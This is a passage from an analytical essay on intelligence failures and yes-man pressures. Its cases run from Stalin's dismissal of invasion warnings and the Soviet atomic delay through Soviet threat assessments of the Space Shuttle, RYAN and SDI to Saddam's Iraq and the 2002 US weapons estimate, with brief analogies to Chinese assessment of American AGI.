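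The Germans ran a disinformation campaign against Stalin that the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes as unprecedented and "largely successful". In early May the German Foreign Office sent its ambassador in Moscow instructions for combating rumours of war, according to ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*. The forecast dates also kept passing without an attack. Golikov's most accurate version, from March, put the invasion at about 20 May. Hitler postponed it, so by June a good report looked like a false alarm.

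On 14 June the state news agency TASS publicly denied that war was coming, so anyone who warned of war after that was contradicting the government. *None so Deaf as Will Not Hear*, an annotated translation of the statement, notes that German reconnaissance planes had flown deep into Soviet territory more than 200 times by 14 June.

### The report of 17 June

The Soviet intelligence station in Berlin sent another warning on 16 June, from a source in the headquarters of the German air force. Pavel Fitin, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, remembered that the warning gave 22 June as the date of the attack. His account appears in the Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015). The version of the warning that Soviet archivists later published does not include a date for the attack. It describes Germany's preparations as complete and an attack as possible at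 any time.

Stalin summoned Fitin and Vsevolod Merkulov, the commissar for state security, on 17 June. He wrote on the report, in obscene terms, that Merkulov could send his "source" back to his mother, and he called the man a disinformer. The source was Harro Schulze-Boysen, an anti-Nazi officer whom the Germans executed the following year.

Historians who blame Stalin's subordinates can point to Golikov, and to Ivan Maisky, the ambassador in London. The British had shown Maisky intelligence on the German build-up, but on 21 June he reported that he still considered an attack unlikely. The historian Jonathan Haslam, interviewed by the University of Cambridge, finds an older cause in intellectual repression and technical backwardness within the Soviet intelligence services. Historians who blame Stalin have the report of 17 June. They also have Vladimir Dekanozov, the ambassador in Berlin,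 who knew what the Kremlin believed and how dangerous it was to disagree. He finally warned that an invasion was imminent, and Stalin apparently concluded that he had fallen for disinformation. (A former Soviet officer who writes as Viktor Suvorov claims that Stalin was about to attack Germany himself. Most historians reject this.)

A more charitable account is that some of the confusion came from the reports Stalin received, and any leader would have had to decide which to believe. Holloway's chapter *Barbarossa and the Bomb*, which takes its title partly from the German code name for the invasion, compares this case with that of the bomb. *Stalin and Intelligence*, Stanford University's summary of the chapter, notes that the reports were not all consistent.

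Pressure to agree best explains the reporting in the spring, when Golikov could still shape how Stalin read the evidence. It doesn't explain why Stalin was unconvinced on 17 June, because by then the report was blunt and its authors were in the room. Stalin's existing beliefs did more harm at that point. He thought Hitler was too rational to open a second front while Britain was undefeated, and he suspected Britain of trying to start a war between Germany and the Soviet Union. Each new warning could therefore look like part of the same British plot, as in Beria's case with the three spies. More honest subordinates might have changed Golikov's conclusions in March, but they would probably not have changed Stalin's mind in June.

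The Soviet system also gave Stalin little help in weighing the evidence. The secret police, the state security service, military intelligence and the diplomats each sent him their own reports, an arrangement close to what Tyler Jost calls a siloed system. Stalin did much of the comparing himself. An independent staff that checked the agencies' claims against each other might have noticed how many unrelated sources agreed, but its members would have needed the courage to tell him.

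### How much of the atomic delay was disbelief

The all-out Soviet effort began three years and ten months after the MAUD report arrived. The war, rather than Beria's suspicion, explains much of the first half of that delay. Until 1943 the Soviet Union was fighting for its survival and could not have spared the factories and workers for a bomb that might be ready in three years.

Scientists also had honest doubts. In February 1941 the physicist Viktor Maslov wrote to the defence commissar proposing an atomic weapon, but leading scientists in Moscow had already strongly criticized the idea. Kurchatov, who had read the intelligence and could speak frankly, was unsure in 1943 that the work was worth doing. Germany, which did not have the British report, also decided against a full programme.

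The shortage of uranium is harder to assess. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. That year Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, and Kurchatov thought this had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Larger deposits were found in 1946 in the Soviet zone of Germany, where Soviet geologists could not have looked before the war ended. But the shortage was partly a result of disbelief, since nobody had seriously prospected in the Soviet Union. The country eventually found as much uranium as it needed once Stalin wanted it.

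Stalin's disbelief did the clearest harm between September 1944, when Kurchatov complained to Beria, and August 1945. The Soviet Union was winning the war, the intelligence was detailed and the project's director was pressing for more. If Stalin had believed his spies, he might have saved those eleven months, and perhaps some more through earlier prospecting. My guess is that he might have had a bomb about a year sooner. Kurchatov's first target was 1947, and the programme missed it by two years for technical reasons, including the closure of its first plutonium reactor for a year. The spies still helped a great deal. *Carnegie Quarterly* reports that the Soviet Union would have needed until 1951 or 1952 without them.

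The summary of Holloway's chapter goes further and calls Stalin "undoubtedly correct" to keep his distance from the intelligence on the bomb. This is hard to dispute for 1941 and 1942, but much less convincing by the summer of 1945. Stalin reversed his policy two weeks after Hiroshima, though he had learned little from the bombing that his agents had not already told him, except that the bomb worked.

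In both cases the Soviet Union collected good intelligence, but its leaders underestimated the threat and responded late. They later made the opposite mistake, overestimating the threat from the American Space Shuttle and missile defence and the risk of an American first strike. The surprise of June 1941 nearly lost them the war, but the atomic delay did them little harm, because the United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and 56 in 1948, and never found a way to win concessions with them. Stalin had four years to catch up. A Chinese leader who dismissed accurate reports about AGI might not have that long, if an American company's lead became decisive within months.

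Beria remained suspicious even with the whole project under his control. When Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure that it was working. At the first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, he found a physicist who had watched the American tests three years earlier and asked him whether the explosion had looked the same.

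## Moscow's reading of the Space Shuttle, missile defence and a feared first strike

Stalin doubted accurate reports about the American atomic bomb and dismissed warnings of the German invasion in June 1941. Soviet leaders in the 1970s and 1980s remembered that invasion and were determined not to be surprised again. Between 1976 and 1987, their analysts assessed the American Space Shuttle, the risk of a surprise nuclear attack, and President Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defence. Part of the Soviet system overestimated the danger each time, and other experts did little to correct the error except in the case of missile defence.

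### A spacecraft that made no economic sense

NASA justified the shuttle by promising that a reusable spacecraft would make launches cheaper. Soviet engineers did the calculations and didn't believe it. In early 1975 Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, two mathematicians at the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, set out to discover the shuttle's real purpose. Their director, Mstislav Keldysh, also headed the Academy of Sciences.

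Their 1976 report began with costs, according to The Space Review's *Target Moscow*. NASA expected the shuttle to put a kilogram into orbit for $350 to $500, compared with at least $2,000 for some existing rockets. The mathematicians noted that the orbiter, the winged craft that carries the crew, made up about two-thirds of the weight that reached orbit, so a throwaway rocket of similar size could carry about three times as much cargo. They were right to doubt NASA's estimate, since the shuttle never became cheap.

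But they assumed that the Americans knew this too and must have a purpose other than saving money. They looked for it in the descent, the part of the flight where the shuttle was better than a rocket. The orbiter could glide about 2,040 kilometres to the side of its path, while a capsule could manage 500 at most. In the 90 minutes that one orbit takes, the Earth's rotation carries Vandenberg Air Force Base in California about 2,000 kilometres to the east. A shuttle could therefore take off from Vandenberg, circle the Earth once and land where it started.

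The Air Force, not NASA, had asked for this ability. The mathematicians also noticed that the shuttle could lift 14.5 tons into a near-polar orbit from Vandenberg and had to be able to land with the same weight. They concluded that military flights from California had determined the design, and that its 29.5-ton capacity from Florida was a by-product.

Soviet analysts believed that a shuttle launched from Vandenberg would cross Eastern Europe or the Soviet Union on its first orbit. It would come from the south, while most Soviet early-warning systems faced north. They concluded that the shuttle was probably an orbital bomber or a reconnaissance craft, and worked out in detail how it could attack Moscow. The orbiter would dive into the atmosphere, drop a nuclear bomb from 67 kilometres up, and use its wings and engines to climb out again and glide home. The bomb would land three or four minutes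 after release.

The attack could not have worked as the report described it, because the orbiter's cargo doors were on its top and could not open during the descent, a problem the report ignored. The report also relied on a translation that called the Defense Department the shuttle's main future user, when the original had called it an important one. It misread an American flight plan as taking the shuttle over Moscow, but the plan's designers had chosen the route specifically to avoid the Soviet Union.

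Soviet analysts knew that NASA planned to carry a European science laboratory and repair satellites, but they called such missions a "good cover", so no evidence of civilian use could have changed their minds. They never seriously considered that NASA might believe its own cost estimates, which is roughly the explanation given in The Space Review.

This seems to have been an honest mistake. Sikharulidze's boss, Keldysh, doubted at first that one man could solve a problem that thousands of engineers elsewhere had failed to solve, so Sikharulidze was not just telling him what he expected to hear. Sikharulidze still defended his conclusions in his 2017 memoir. He may have been misled more by his training than by his ambition, because he had spent years designing re-entry paths for Soviet lunar capsules, which skipped off the atmosphere much like the bomber he imagined.

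### The decision to build Buran

The report came too late to persuade Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to build Buran, a Soviet shuttle, as The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* points out. Several veterans of the Soviet space programme said that the report had persuaded him, but the government approved Buran in a secret decree on 17 February 1976, nine days before the institute printed the first version. Keldysh signed the report on 24 March. Emil Popov, who attended many of the meetings that led to the decision, later denied that the study had played any role.

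Nobody has produced evidence that Brezhnev heard the conclusions earlier, although work on the study had begun a year before. Keldysh himself seems to have needed convincing at a briefing in late March.

The decree shows that fear of the American shuttle, though not the study, drove the decision. Its first stated aim was to counter the "likely adversary" and its military use of space. It called for a vehicle that could carry 30 tons to orbit and bring 20 tons back, close to the American specification.

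Other institutes had also been studying the shuttle. Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the country's leading space research institute, recalled that the Americans had been launching less than 150 tons a year but were now planning 60 flights a year, which would take 1,770 tons up and bring 820 tons down. He concluded that they wanted to test large laser weapons in orbit and bring them back for modification. His figure of 1,770 tons equals 60 loads of 29.5 tons, the most the shuttle could carry, so it assumes that every flight would be full. The shuttles flew just over 130 times in thirty years, little more than NASA had planned for two years.

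Mozzhorin gave this account in a 1995 interview, and we don't know whether his institute reached this view before the decree. In June 1974, his institute and five others finished a joint study, which found that a Soviet shuttle made little economic sense. The leadership had good advice about the cost and built Buran anyway, apparently because it thought strategic parity required a shuttle.

The report by the two mathematicians probably strengthened a commitment the leaders had already made. The two men also benefited from it. Their institute gained a larger role in Buran, and they took two of the Academy's three seats on the council that oversaw the programme. Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, who was in charge of building Buran's airframe and had designed a spaceplane himself, called their report "nonsense". He was probably its best-qualified reader, and he had no professional reason to play down the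 threat that justified his project. His opinion had no visible effect. Buran flew once, without a crew, in 1988, and the programme ended in 1992.

### Operation RYAN

In the spring of 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He made finding evidence of this the KGB's top priority. The search became known as Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". One of the fullest accounts is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015.

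The KGB created a special institute to run the operation but refused the institute's request for more time to plan, and some officers thought the rush led to badly thought-out instructions. Andropov also pressed the Czechoslovak intelligence service to help and complained that its response was weak. Czechoslovakia's interior minister then told the country's leaders, in an emotional presentation, that the Americans would sooner or later launch a surprise nuclear attack. He may have changed his mind, or he may simply have learned what Moscow wanted to hear.

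KGB stations abroad were to look for NATO's war plans and for indirect signs of preparations for war. The American review lists movements of money, gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings. East German records cited in the historian Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) give many more, including full car parks at the White House, officials who suddenly left dinners together, blood drives, mass slaughter of livestock and museums that closed to evacuate their collections. The East German security chief, Erich Mielke, complained in 1983 that the list was too narrow. The services did not settle the final version, which had 292 items, until 1986.

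A long list of weak signs will produce some alarms even in ordinary times. If each of the 292 signs had a 5% chance of appearing in any two weeks for innocent reasons, a two-week report would contain about 15 of them on average. To tell whether 15 was unusual, analysts in Moscow would have needed records of how many signs appeared in ordinary two-week periods, and no such records existed when the operation began.

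In February 1983 Moscow ordered its London station and others in NATO countries to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. This was sensible in principle, because a leader learns more from a regular report of "nothing" than from silence. But the same orders said that the threat of war was growing, so an officer who kept reporting nothing might have looked lazy or unobservant.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said stations had to pass on alarming information even if they doubted it. According to the advisory board, none of the London officers who handled political reporting for RYAN believed an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought their station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

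The London officers had almost the opposite incentives to an official who holds back a warning for fear of a false alarm. If an officer loses four units of credit for missing a real sign and one for a false alarm, he should report anything with more than a one-in-five chance of being real. If he loses nothing for false alarms, he should report everything.

Andropov led his officers to think he expected an American attack, but he may not have expected one. In July 1981 he told Mielke privately that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought it wanted enough military superiority to force the Soviet Union into submission without fighting. If that was his real view, he was asking for signs of an attack as a precaution, and his subordinates mistook the request for a statement of his opinion.

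### The KGB's computer model

The KGB also tried to calculate the danger with a computer model. In the late 1970s it told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without one, and the Politburo approved it. According to the advisory board, the model went into use in 1979. It drew on 40,000 weighted pieces of information about military, political and economic strength, based on factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 people kept it up to date, and the Politburo received reports every month.

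The model set American power at 100. The experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. In 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

This number looked more objective than it was, because experts had chosen the weights and only a war could have shown whether 45 was right. The board suspected that a numerical score appealed to the Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. But the board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans, and could not tell how much it influenced the Politburo.

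The leaders did get unwelcome news about their own country from the model. Some in the KGB had expected the Soviet position to improve, but the score showed it getting worse. Chinese officials in 1958 had concealed their own failures, whereas the KGB was not responsible for the Soviet economy, and a growing danger made its work more important.

### The war scare of 1983

On 7 November 1983 NATO began Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which officers practised the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. Relations were already terrible. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. The advisory board concluded that Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, but Miles argues that they did not.

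| | Advisory board (1990) | Miles (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| RYAN in 1983 | A working computer model with monthly reports | A research project that nobody trusted yet |
| Soviet alert | Flights stopped, and aircraft stood ready with nuclear weapons | Limited local measures, normal during a large NATO exercise |
| End of the alert | By 11 November | 9 November, when the exercise moved to nuclear use |
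| Soviet leaders | Genuinely worried, though it was hard to tell how much | Tense, but not expecting an attack |
| Main evidence | American and British intelligence | East European archives and interviews with Soviet officials |

The two accounts of RYAN may partly describe different things. The KGB could have been using a crude model of relative strength while the joint system for analysing hundreds of warning signs was still unfinished. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYAN had yet to be made, so the leaders seem unlikely to have relied on it for a decision about nuclear war a month later.

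Miles has good evidence that Moscow's allies understood the exercise. East German officers knew its scenario in advance, and according to one report, the scenario did not reflect how NATO saw the international situation. The East Germans also had a spy at NATO headquarters who saw no preparations for war. The Politburo's next two meetings, on 15 and 24 November, dealt mainly with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, already a Politburo member, later said the exercise had never come to his attention.

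Much of the case for a near-war rests on Gordievsky's memory. He recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it in the archives. Miles also cites the night of 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system reported a mass missile launch from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. They would probably have hesitated if they had expected an attack.

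However, Soviet officials interviewed years later had reasons to deny that they had panicked, and East European archives show only what Moscow told its allies or what those allies learned for themselves. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was too ill to attend the Politburo, and his bodyguards said that he held no emergency meetings at his bedside. Miles suggests that the Soviet alert was partly meant to show Washington that Soviet forces were ready. This is hard to reconcile with the board's finding that commanders ordered many of the measures to be kept secret, since Washington was not meant to see them.

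The National Security Archive (2015), an American research group that fought for twelve years to get the board's report released, says the report shows the war scare was real. In an earlier publication, the group gave a more careful answer, that Soviet leaders were both posturing and afraid. The best reading is probably that they feared America would one day be strong enough to strike first, and that a few commanders took precautions in November in case that day had come. The evidence that anyone in the Kremlin seriously considered striking first is very weak.

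The reports from London were inflated whichever account is right. If Miles is right, the leaders and many intelligence professionals mostly discounted them. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". Their doubts would have limited the harm, but might also have led them to discount a real warning from the same stations.

American intelligence made the opposite mistake, according to the advisory board. In 1984, American analysts stated confidently that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the analysts should have set out each plausible explanation, with its probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. Even if a war scare seemed unlikely, the possibility deserved attention, because ignoring a real one could have been dangerous.

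### Reagan's missile shield

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Critics called it Star Wars. Andropov replied in the party newspaper *Pravda* that the programme was part of an American attempt to gain the ability to strike first.

The argument had some logic. The advisory board estimated that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required, or roughly 1,500. A shield that stopped nine in ten of those would leave 150. That might still have deterred an American president, but Soviet planners could no longer be sure it would. The argument's weak point was its assumption that a shield could stop nine warheads in ten. Reagan himself wrote in his diary that the programme might take twenty years or more.

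Most accounts of SDI rely almost entirely on American sources, according to *The Strategic Offense Initiative* in Physics Today. The arms researcher Pavel Podvig used official Soviet documents instead in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017). They show that Moscow was seriously concerned about the programme but never had a single view of it. Podvig explained in an earlier version (2013) that policy emerged from a complicated process involving the military, the defence industry and the political leadership.

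The defence industry had the most to gain from alarm. Soviet design bureaus, which developed weapons, competed for state money, and SDI gave them a new argument for old projects. In 1985 the leadership approved a large package of research on missile defences, space weapons and ways to defeat an American shield. Much of this work had begun before Reagan's speech, so it is hard to say how much money SDI added. The bureaus could raise alarm without lying, because a designer who had spent ten years on lasers could sincerely believe that the Americans were about to succeed with them.

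Some of the country's leading scientists disagreed. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, knew how little Soviet research on beam weapons had achieved. He and Roald Sagdeev, who headed the Academy's Space Research Institute, belonged to a group that argued the Soviet Union could overcome a space-based shield for a small fraction of the shield's cost. It could add warheads and decoys, or design missiles whose engines burned for less time, giving lasers less time to hit them. It could also attack the shield's satellites, which follow predictable orbits. The American defence would have to work against all of these measures at once.

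This advice had advantages over the warnings about the shuttle. American physicists were arguing publicly about whether SDI could work, so Soviet scientists could compare their reasoning with that of people who knew the programme better. Whether SDI could work was also mostly a question of physics, while RYAN's officers had to guess at intentions. And Velikhov had access to Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985 and was willing to listen.

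Gorbachev still took some time to act on it. In October 1986 his summit with Reagan in Reykjavik failed because he insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory. The following February the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, argued at a forum in Moscow that the shield would never be effective and should not hold up disarmament. Two weeks later Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition of a treaty on medium-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed in December 1987. Gorbachev's advisers were also pressing him in this direction, so Sakharov's speech may not have been decisive.

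The scientists changed the leadership's beliefs more than its spending. According to Podvig (2013), the Soviet Union started several projects in the mid-1980s to build new intercontinental missiles that could get past a system like SDI. This was much cheaper than copying the American shield, and it also suited the missile designers. The Soviet Union also kept funding space weapons. In May 1987 the rocket built to launch Buran made its first flight, carrying a mock-up of an orbital laser station, which failed to reach orbit. Sagdeev later said that the Americans had exaggerated SDI's promise and the Russians had taken it too seriously.

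### Why the alarms were too loud

The leaders had asked for signs of threat, and the agencies gained by supplying them. RYAN is the clearest example. Andropov had announced what he was looking for, his officers faced little penalty for a false alarm, and the KGB acquired a new institute and a larger role in strategic warning. SDI gave the design bureaus a reason to ask for more research money. The shuttle is a weaker example, since the two mathematicians started work on their own initiative and believed what they wrote. But the government had already decided that the shuttle was a military threat, so it rewarded them for explaining why and ignored the engineer who thought they were wrong.

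American AI companies could puzzle an analyst in Beijing much as the shuttle puzzled Moscow. She might calculate that an American company cannot earn back what it is spending on computing and conclude that the stated commercial purpose is a cover for a secret military project. Her calculation could be right even if there is no such project, because the company's investors may be too optimistic.

A direct order from Xi to watch for American AGI would have a more predictable effect, because if every intelligence station had to report regularly on signs such as researchers who stop publishing or sudden purchases of electricity, every report would include some of them, whether or not a breakthrough was near. The best correction would probably come from Chinese AI researchers who could test the intelligence agencies' claims and reach Xi without going through those agencies. They could judge a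 published method much as Velikhov judged SDI, but an American company's unreleased system would be harder to judge because they could not test it.

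## Iraq before the 2003 war: two governments misinformed

In March 2003 an American-led coalition invaded Iraq to disarm it of weapons of mass destruction it did not have. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president since 1979, had not expected the Americans to try to reach Baghdad, and their tanks were in the city within three weeks. A dictatorship and a democracy had misjudged each other, and investigators later examined why.

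Most of the Iraqi evidence comes from two American studies. The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), by the US military's Joint Center for Operational Analysis, draws on captured documents, recordings of Saddam's meetings and interviews with his generals and ministers. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to look for weapons of mass destruction, questioned many of the same people. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of its 2004 report, describes how Saddam governed. According to History News Network, the military found its interviewees credible because many told similar stories. But those who feared prosecution shared a motive to blame Saddam, and the Survey Group noticed that detainees tended to blame people who were dead or had fled. The recordings and documents are better evidence because nobody made them for American interrogators.

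### Good news for Saddam

Iraqi officers knew the story of a brigadier who had spent over a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraqi ones. According to an older story, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice in 1982, during the war with Iran. The health minister suggested that he step down until there was peace, and Saddam had him killed and sent the dismembered body to the minister's wife. Both American studies include this account, but their source seems to be the same man, who was related to the minister and later ran Iraq's weapons industry. Rumours that Saddam executed anyone who contradicted him also circulated among senior officials, and could silence them as effectively as real executions.

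At a military conference in December 1995, Raad Hamdani, a Republican Guard officer, told Saddam that Iraq was falling further behind the United States and should replace its heavy mechanized army with light infantry trained for guerrilla war. Saddam pointed at the assembled officers and said that if Hamdani were right, they would all be dead. Other speakers who had planned to say something similar changed their reports. Two days later the air force was due to tell Saddam that it would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of spare parts and training, but it told him instead that it would be stronger.

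This is Hamdani's own account, and it portrays him favorably. But he later commanded a Republican Guard corps, so the officers who changed their reports may have overestimated the danger. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis suspects that Saddam's anger was partly an act. In December 2002 several Guard commanders decided to tell him how unready their forces were. His secretary met them first and said, "You must make him happy", and they lied to Saddam again.

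Even Saddam's son Qusay, who supervised the Republican Guard, hid bad news from him. In 2000 Saddam told Qusay to do something about 70 military vehicles that would not move. Mechanics took money for the repairs, then cleaned and painted the vehicles. When an inspector asked drivers to move them across the yard, none of the vehicles would start. Qusay had already told his father that they worked, so he ordered his staff not to tell Saddam otherwise. Like the Chinese officials who could not correct their harvest figures in 1959, he could not correct his report without admitting that it was false.

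Weapons developers could gain money, as well as avoid punishment, by misleading Saddam. The Military Industrialization Commission, which ran the arms industry, accepted projects that it knew were impossible. When Saddam asked about progress, it faked plans and designs, according to a senior officer. The navy ordered boats from the commission and had none when the war began about three years later. Tariq Aziz, a deputy prime minister, called the commission's staff liars who wanted money and cars, and asked why their secret weapons, if they existed, had not worked.

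The commission's head, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, blamed inventors who went around him. Saddam liked to hear from scientists directly, a kind of bypass channel. In January 2000 a retired defence scientist used it to win Saddam's support for a drone that Huwaysh opposed, and the project never got beyond two prototypes. In late 2002 Saddam ordered the commission to give a young hacker anything he needed to infect American satellites with a computer virus. According to Huwaysh, Saddam's gifts encouraged poorly paid professors to exaggerate their results. A bypass channel stops officials from blocking bad news or unfounded claims, and Saddam knew too little about the technology to recognize the unfounded claims himself.

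Saddam knew that his subordinates lied. During the war with Iran he had visited units and asked pointed questions, but by 1998 he had mostly stopped. He feared assassination, and he claimed to have used a telephone only twice since 1990. His ministers travelled to meetings in vehicles with blacked-out windows, and his vice-president sometimes needed three days to reach him. These precautions may have kept him alive, but he now depended on written reports from the people he had once checked up on.

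### Why he thought Baghdad was safe

Saddam's largest mistake was about American intentions, and his subordinates were less to blame for it. He had concluded on his own that Americans could not bear casualties. They had given up in Vietnam after 58,000 deaths, while Iraq had lost 51,000 men in a single battle with Iran. They had left Somalia after losing fewer than 20 men in Mogadishu. In the 1991 Gulf War they had driven his army out of Kuwait without going on to Baghdad, and since then they had mostly punished him from the air. He also expected France and Russia, whose companies had valuable contracts in Iraq, to prevent an invasion. At worst, he thought, the Americans might occupy the south. His examples were accurate, but he did not grasp how much the September 11 attacks had changed what Americans would risk.

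Iraqi intelligence noticed the preparations for war. Its military attachés reported American troops arriving in the region, and the director of military intelligence recalled that the same information was on the internet. But Saddam reserved interpretation for himself. In 1990 he had told his advisers that he forbade the intelligence services to draw conclusions about America from the press, because "that is my specialty". By 2002 the services were collecting work by serious American analysts, but they gave equal weight to material from the fringe politician Lyndon LaRouche.

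Iraqi commanders later disagreed about what they had expected. The head of the air force said he had thought the Americans would fight in the south and go home, as in 1991. The director of military intelligence said most knowledgeable Iraqis outside Saddam's circle secretly expected an occupation. The first account suggests an honest mistake, while the second suggests that people were afraid to say what they expected. Claiming foresight was more flattering after the war, so the admissions of error are perhaps easier to believe.

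In 2002 Saddam drafted a speech to party leaders saying that the United States would not attack because it already had what it wanted in the region. Aziz objected and carefully persuaded him to cut some of this, but Saddam made the same argument in public a month before the war.

Saddam's confidence affected how he prepared. He left the oil wells and bridges intact because he expected to need them after the war, partly to move troops against an uprising, which he feared more than an invasion. To guard against a coup, he kept most of his army out of Baghdad and denied it maps of the city, an extreme form of the loyalty-competence trade-off. On 18 December 2002 the Republican Guard's chief of staff presented a new plan to defend Baghdad in four concentric rings. Hamdani objected, but Qusay replied that his father had already signed it. On 30 March, with American tanks about 100 miles south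 of Baghdad, Saddam's secretary instructed the foreign minister to tell France and Russia that Iraq would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal.

Better reports about his own army would not have saved Saddam once the invasion began, because the difference in strength was too great. They might have mattered a year or two earlier, when he could still have tried harder to convince the world that he had disarmed. But the Joint Center for Operational Analysis doubts that accurate information would have prevented disaster, because Saddam trusted his intuition, and even his dreams, over advice.

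### What Washington believed about the weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint judgment on Iraq's weapons for the government's senior leaders, called a National Intelligence Estimate. Senators who would soon vote on whether to authorize a war had requested it, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. The table compares its main claims with what investigators found.

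| Subject | The estimate of October 2002 | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Iraq had them, probably 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent | No stockpile |
| Biological weapons | Iraq had them, and mobile plants to make more | No weapons and no mobile plants |
| Nuclear weapons | Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it | No attempt to restart the programme |
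| Missiles | Some exceeded the range that the UN allowed, and a few dozen older Scuds might remain | Some did exceed the limit, but there were no Scuds |

Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group's investigation, told the Senate that a few weapons might still be hidden but that this was unlikely, according to RFE/RL. His report concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once UN sanctions ended. The agencies were roughly right about Saddam's ambitions, but the estimate described Iraq as already having weapons in 2002.

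Much of the American error about Iraq's weapons came from two pieces of evidence. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which knew most about centrifuges, correctly thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants came mainly from an Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. The Germans did not let the CIA question him before the war.

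Because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes from UN inspectors in the 1990s, American analysts also tended to take missing evidence as a sign of better hiding. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons when the inspectors returned in November 2002, and gave them a 30% chance of finding any that existed. When they found no stockpiles in nearly four months, she should have lowered her estimate only to 86%. If she had put their chance at 80%, she should have lowered it to 64%. Her estimate therefore depended heavily on how well she thought Iraq could hide weapons, which she was judging from its behaviour a decade earlier.

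Saddam's way of governing made it easier for the Americans to believe wrongly that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. He wanted inspectors to conclude that the weapons were gone, but he also wanted Iran and Israel to keep suspecting that Iraq had them. Many members of his own Revolutionary Command Council learned only in late 2002 that Iraq had none. When he decided to cooperate with the inspectors, factory managers kept obstructing them because they thought he wanted them to. His vice-president had to spend three hours persuading weapons staff that the policy had changed.

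American officials then mistook Iraq's cooperation for deceit. They intercepted a message in which one Republican Guard commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis concludes that the Iraqis were clearing out traces of old programmes to comply with the UN, but Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the message to the UN Security Council in February 2003 as evidence of concealment. The CIA's confidence even led at least one senior Iraqi official to suspect that Iraq might have secret weapons after all.

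The United States had overestimated a rival's weapons before. In the late 1950s its agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By late 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, far fewer than the United States had.

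### The argument over political pressure

President George W. Bush appointed a commission in 2004 to investigate the intelligence failures. Laurence Silberman, a Republican judge, and Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, chaired it. The Belfer Center's *Iraq WMD Commission* (2005) records that in March 2005 the commission told Bush the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgments about Iraq's weapons. It blamed a shortage of good intelligence, poor analysis and a failure to tell policymakers how weak the evidence was.

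The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgments, but it acknowledged that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that discouraged doubt. It had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The New York Sun's editorial *The Robb-Silberman Report* nonetheless treated the lack of evidence as settling the matter. According to The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'*, Silberman suggested when pressed that a stream of exaggerated reports had misled Bush, which would put him in a position a little like Saddam's.

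Critics found evidence in the commission's own report against its conclusion that there had been no politicization. Slate's *The Big Idea* cited the dispute over aluminium tubes, in which the CIA's view prevailed over that of the Energy Department's experts. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) cited two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. Their treatment shows that the CIA punished doubt, but not that the White House asked it to. The commission had placed their story at the very end of its section on Iraq, just after that conclusion.

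The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues more generally that leaders are most likely to politicize intelligence when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face serious opposition at home, because they then need the agencies' authority to win the argument. Bush was in that position in 2002. Rovner notes that the agencies had been fairly cautious about Iraq in earlier years and became much more certain as the administration made its case for war, though they had little new evidence. The pressure could be indirect, since analysts could tell which conclusion the president preferred without an order, just as the worker in Prendergast's yes-man model agrees with her supervisor without being told to.

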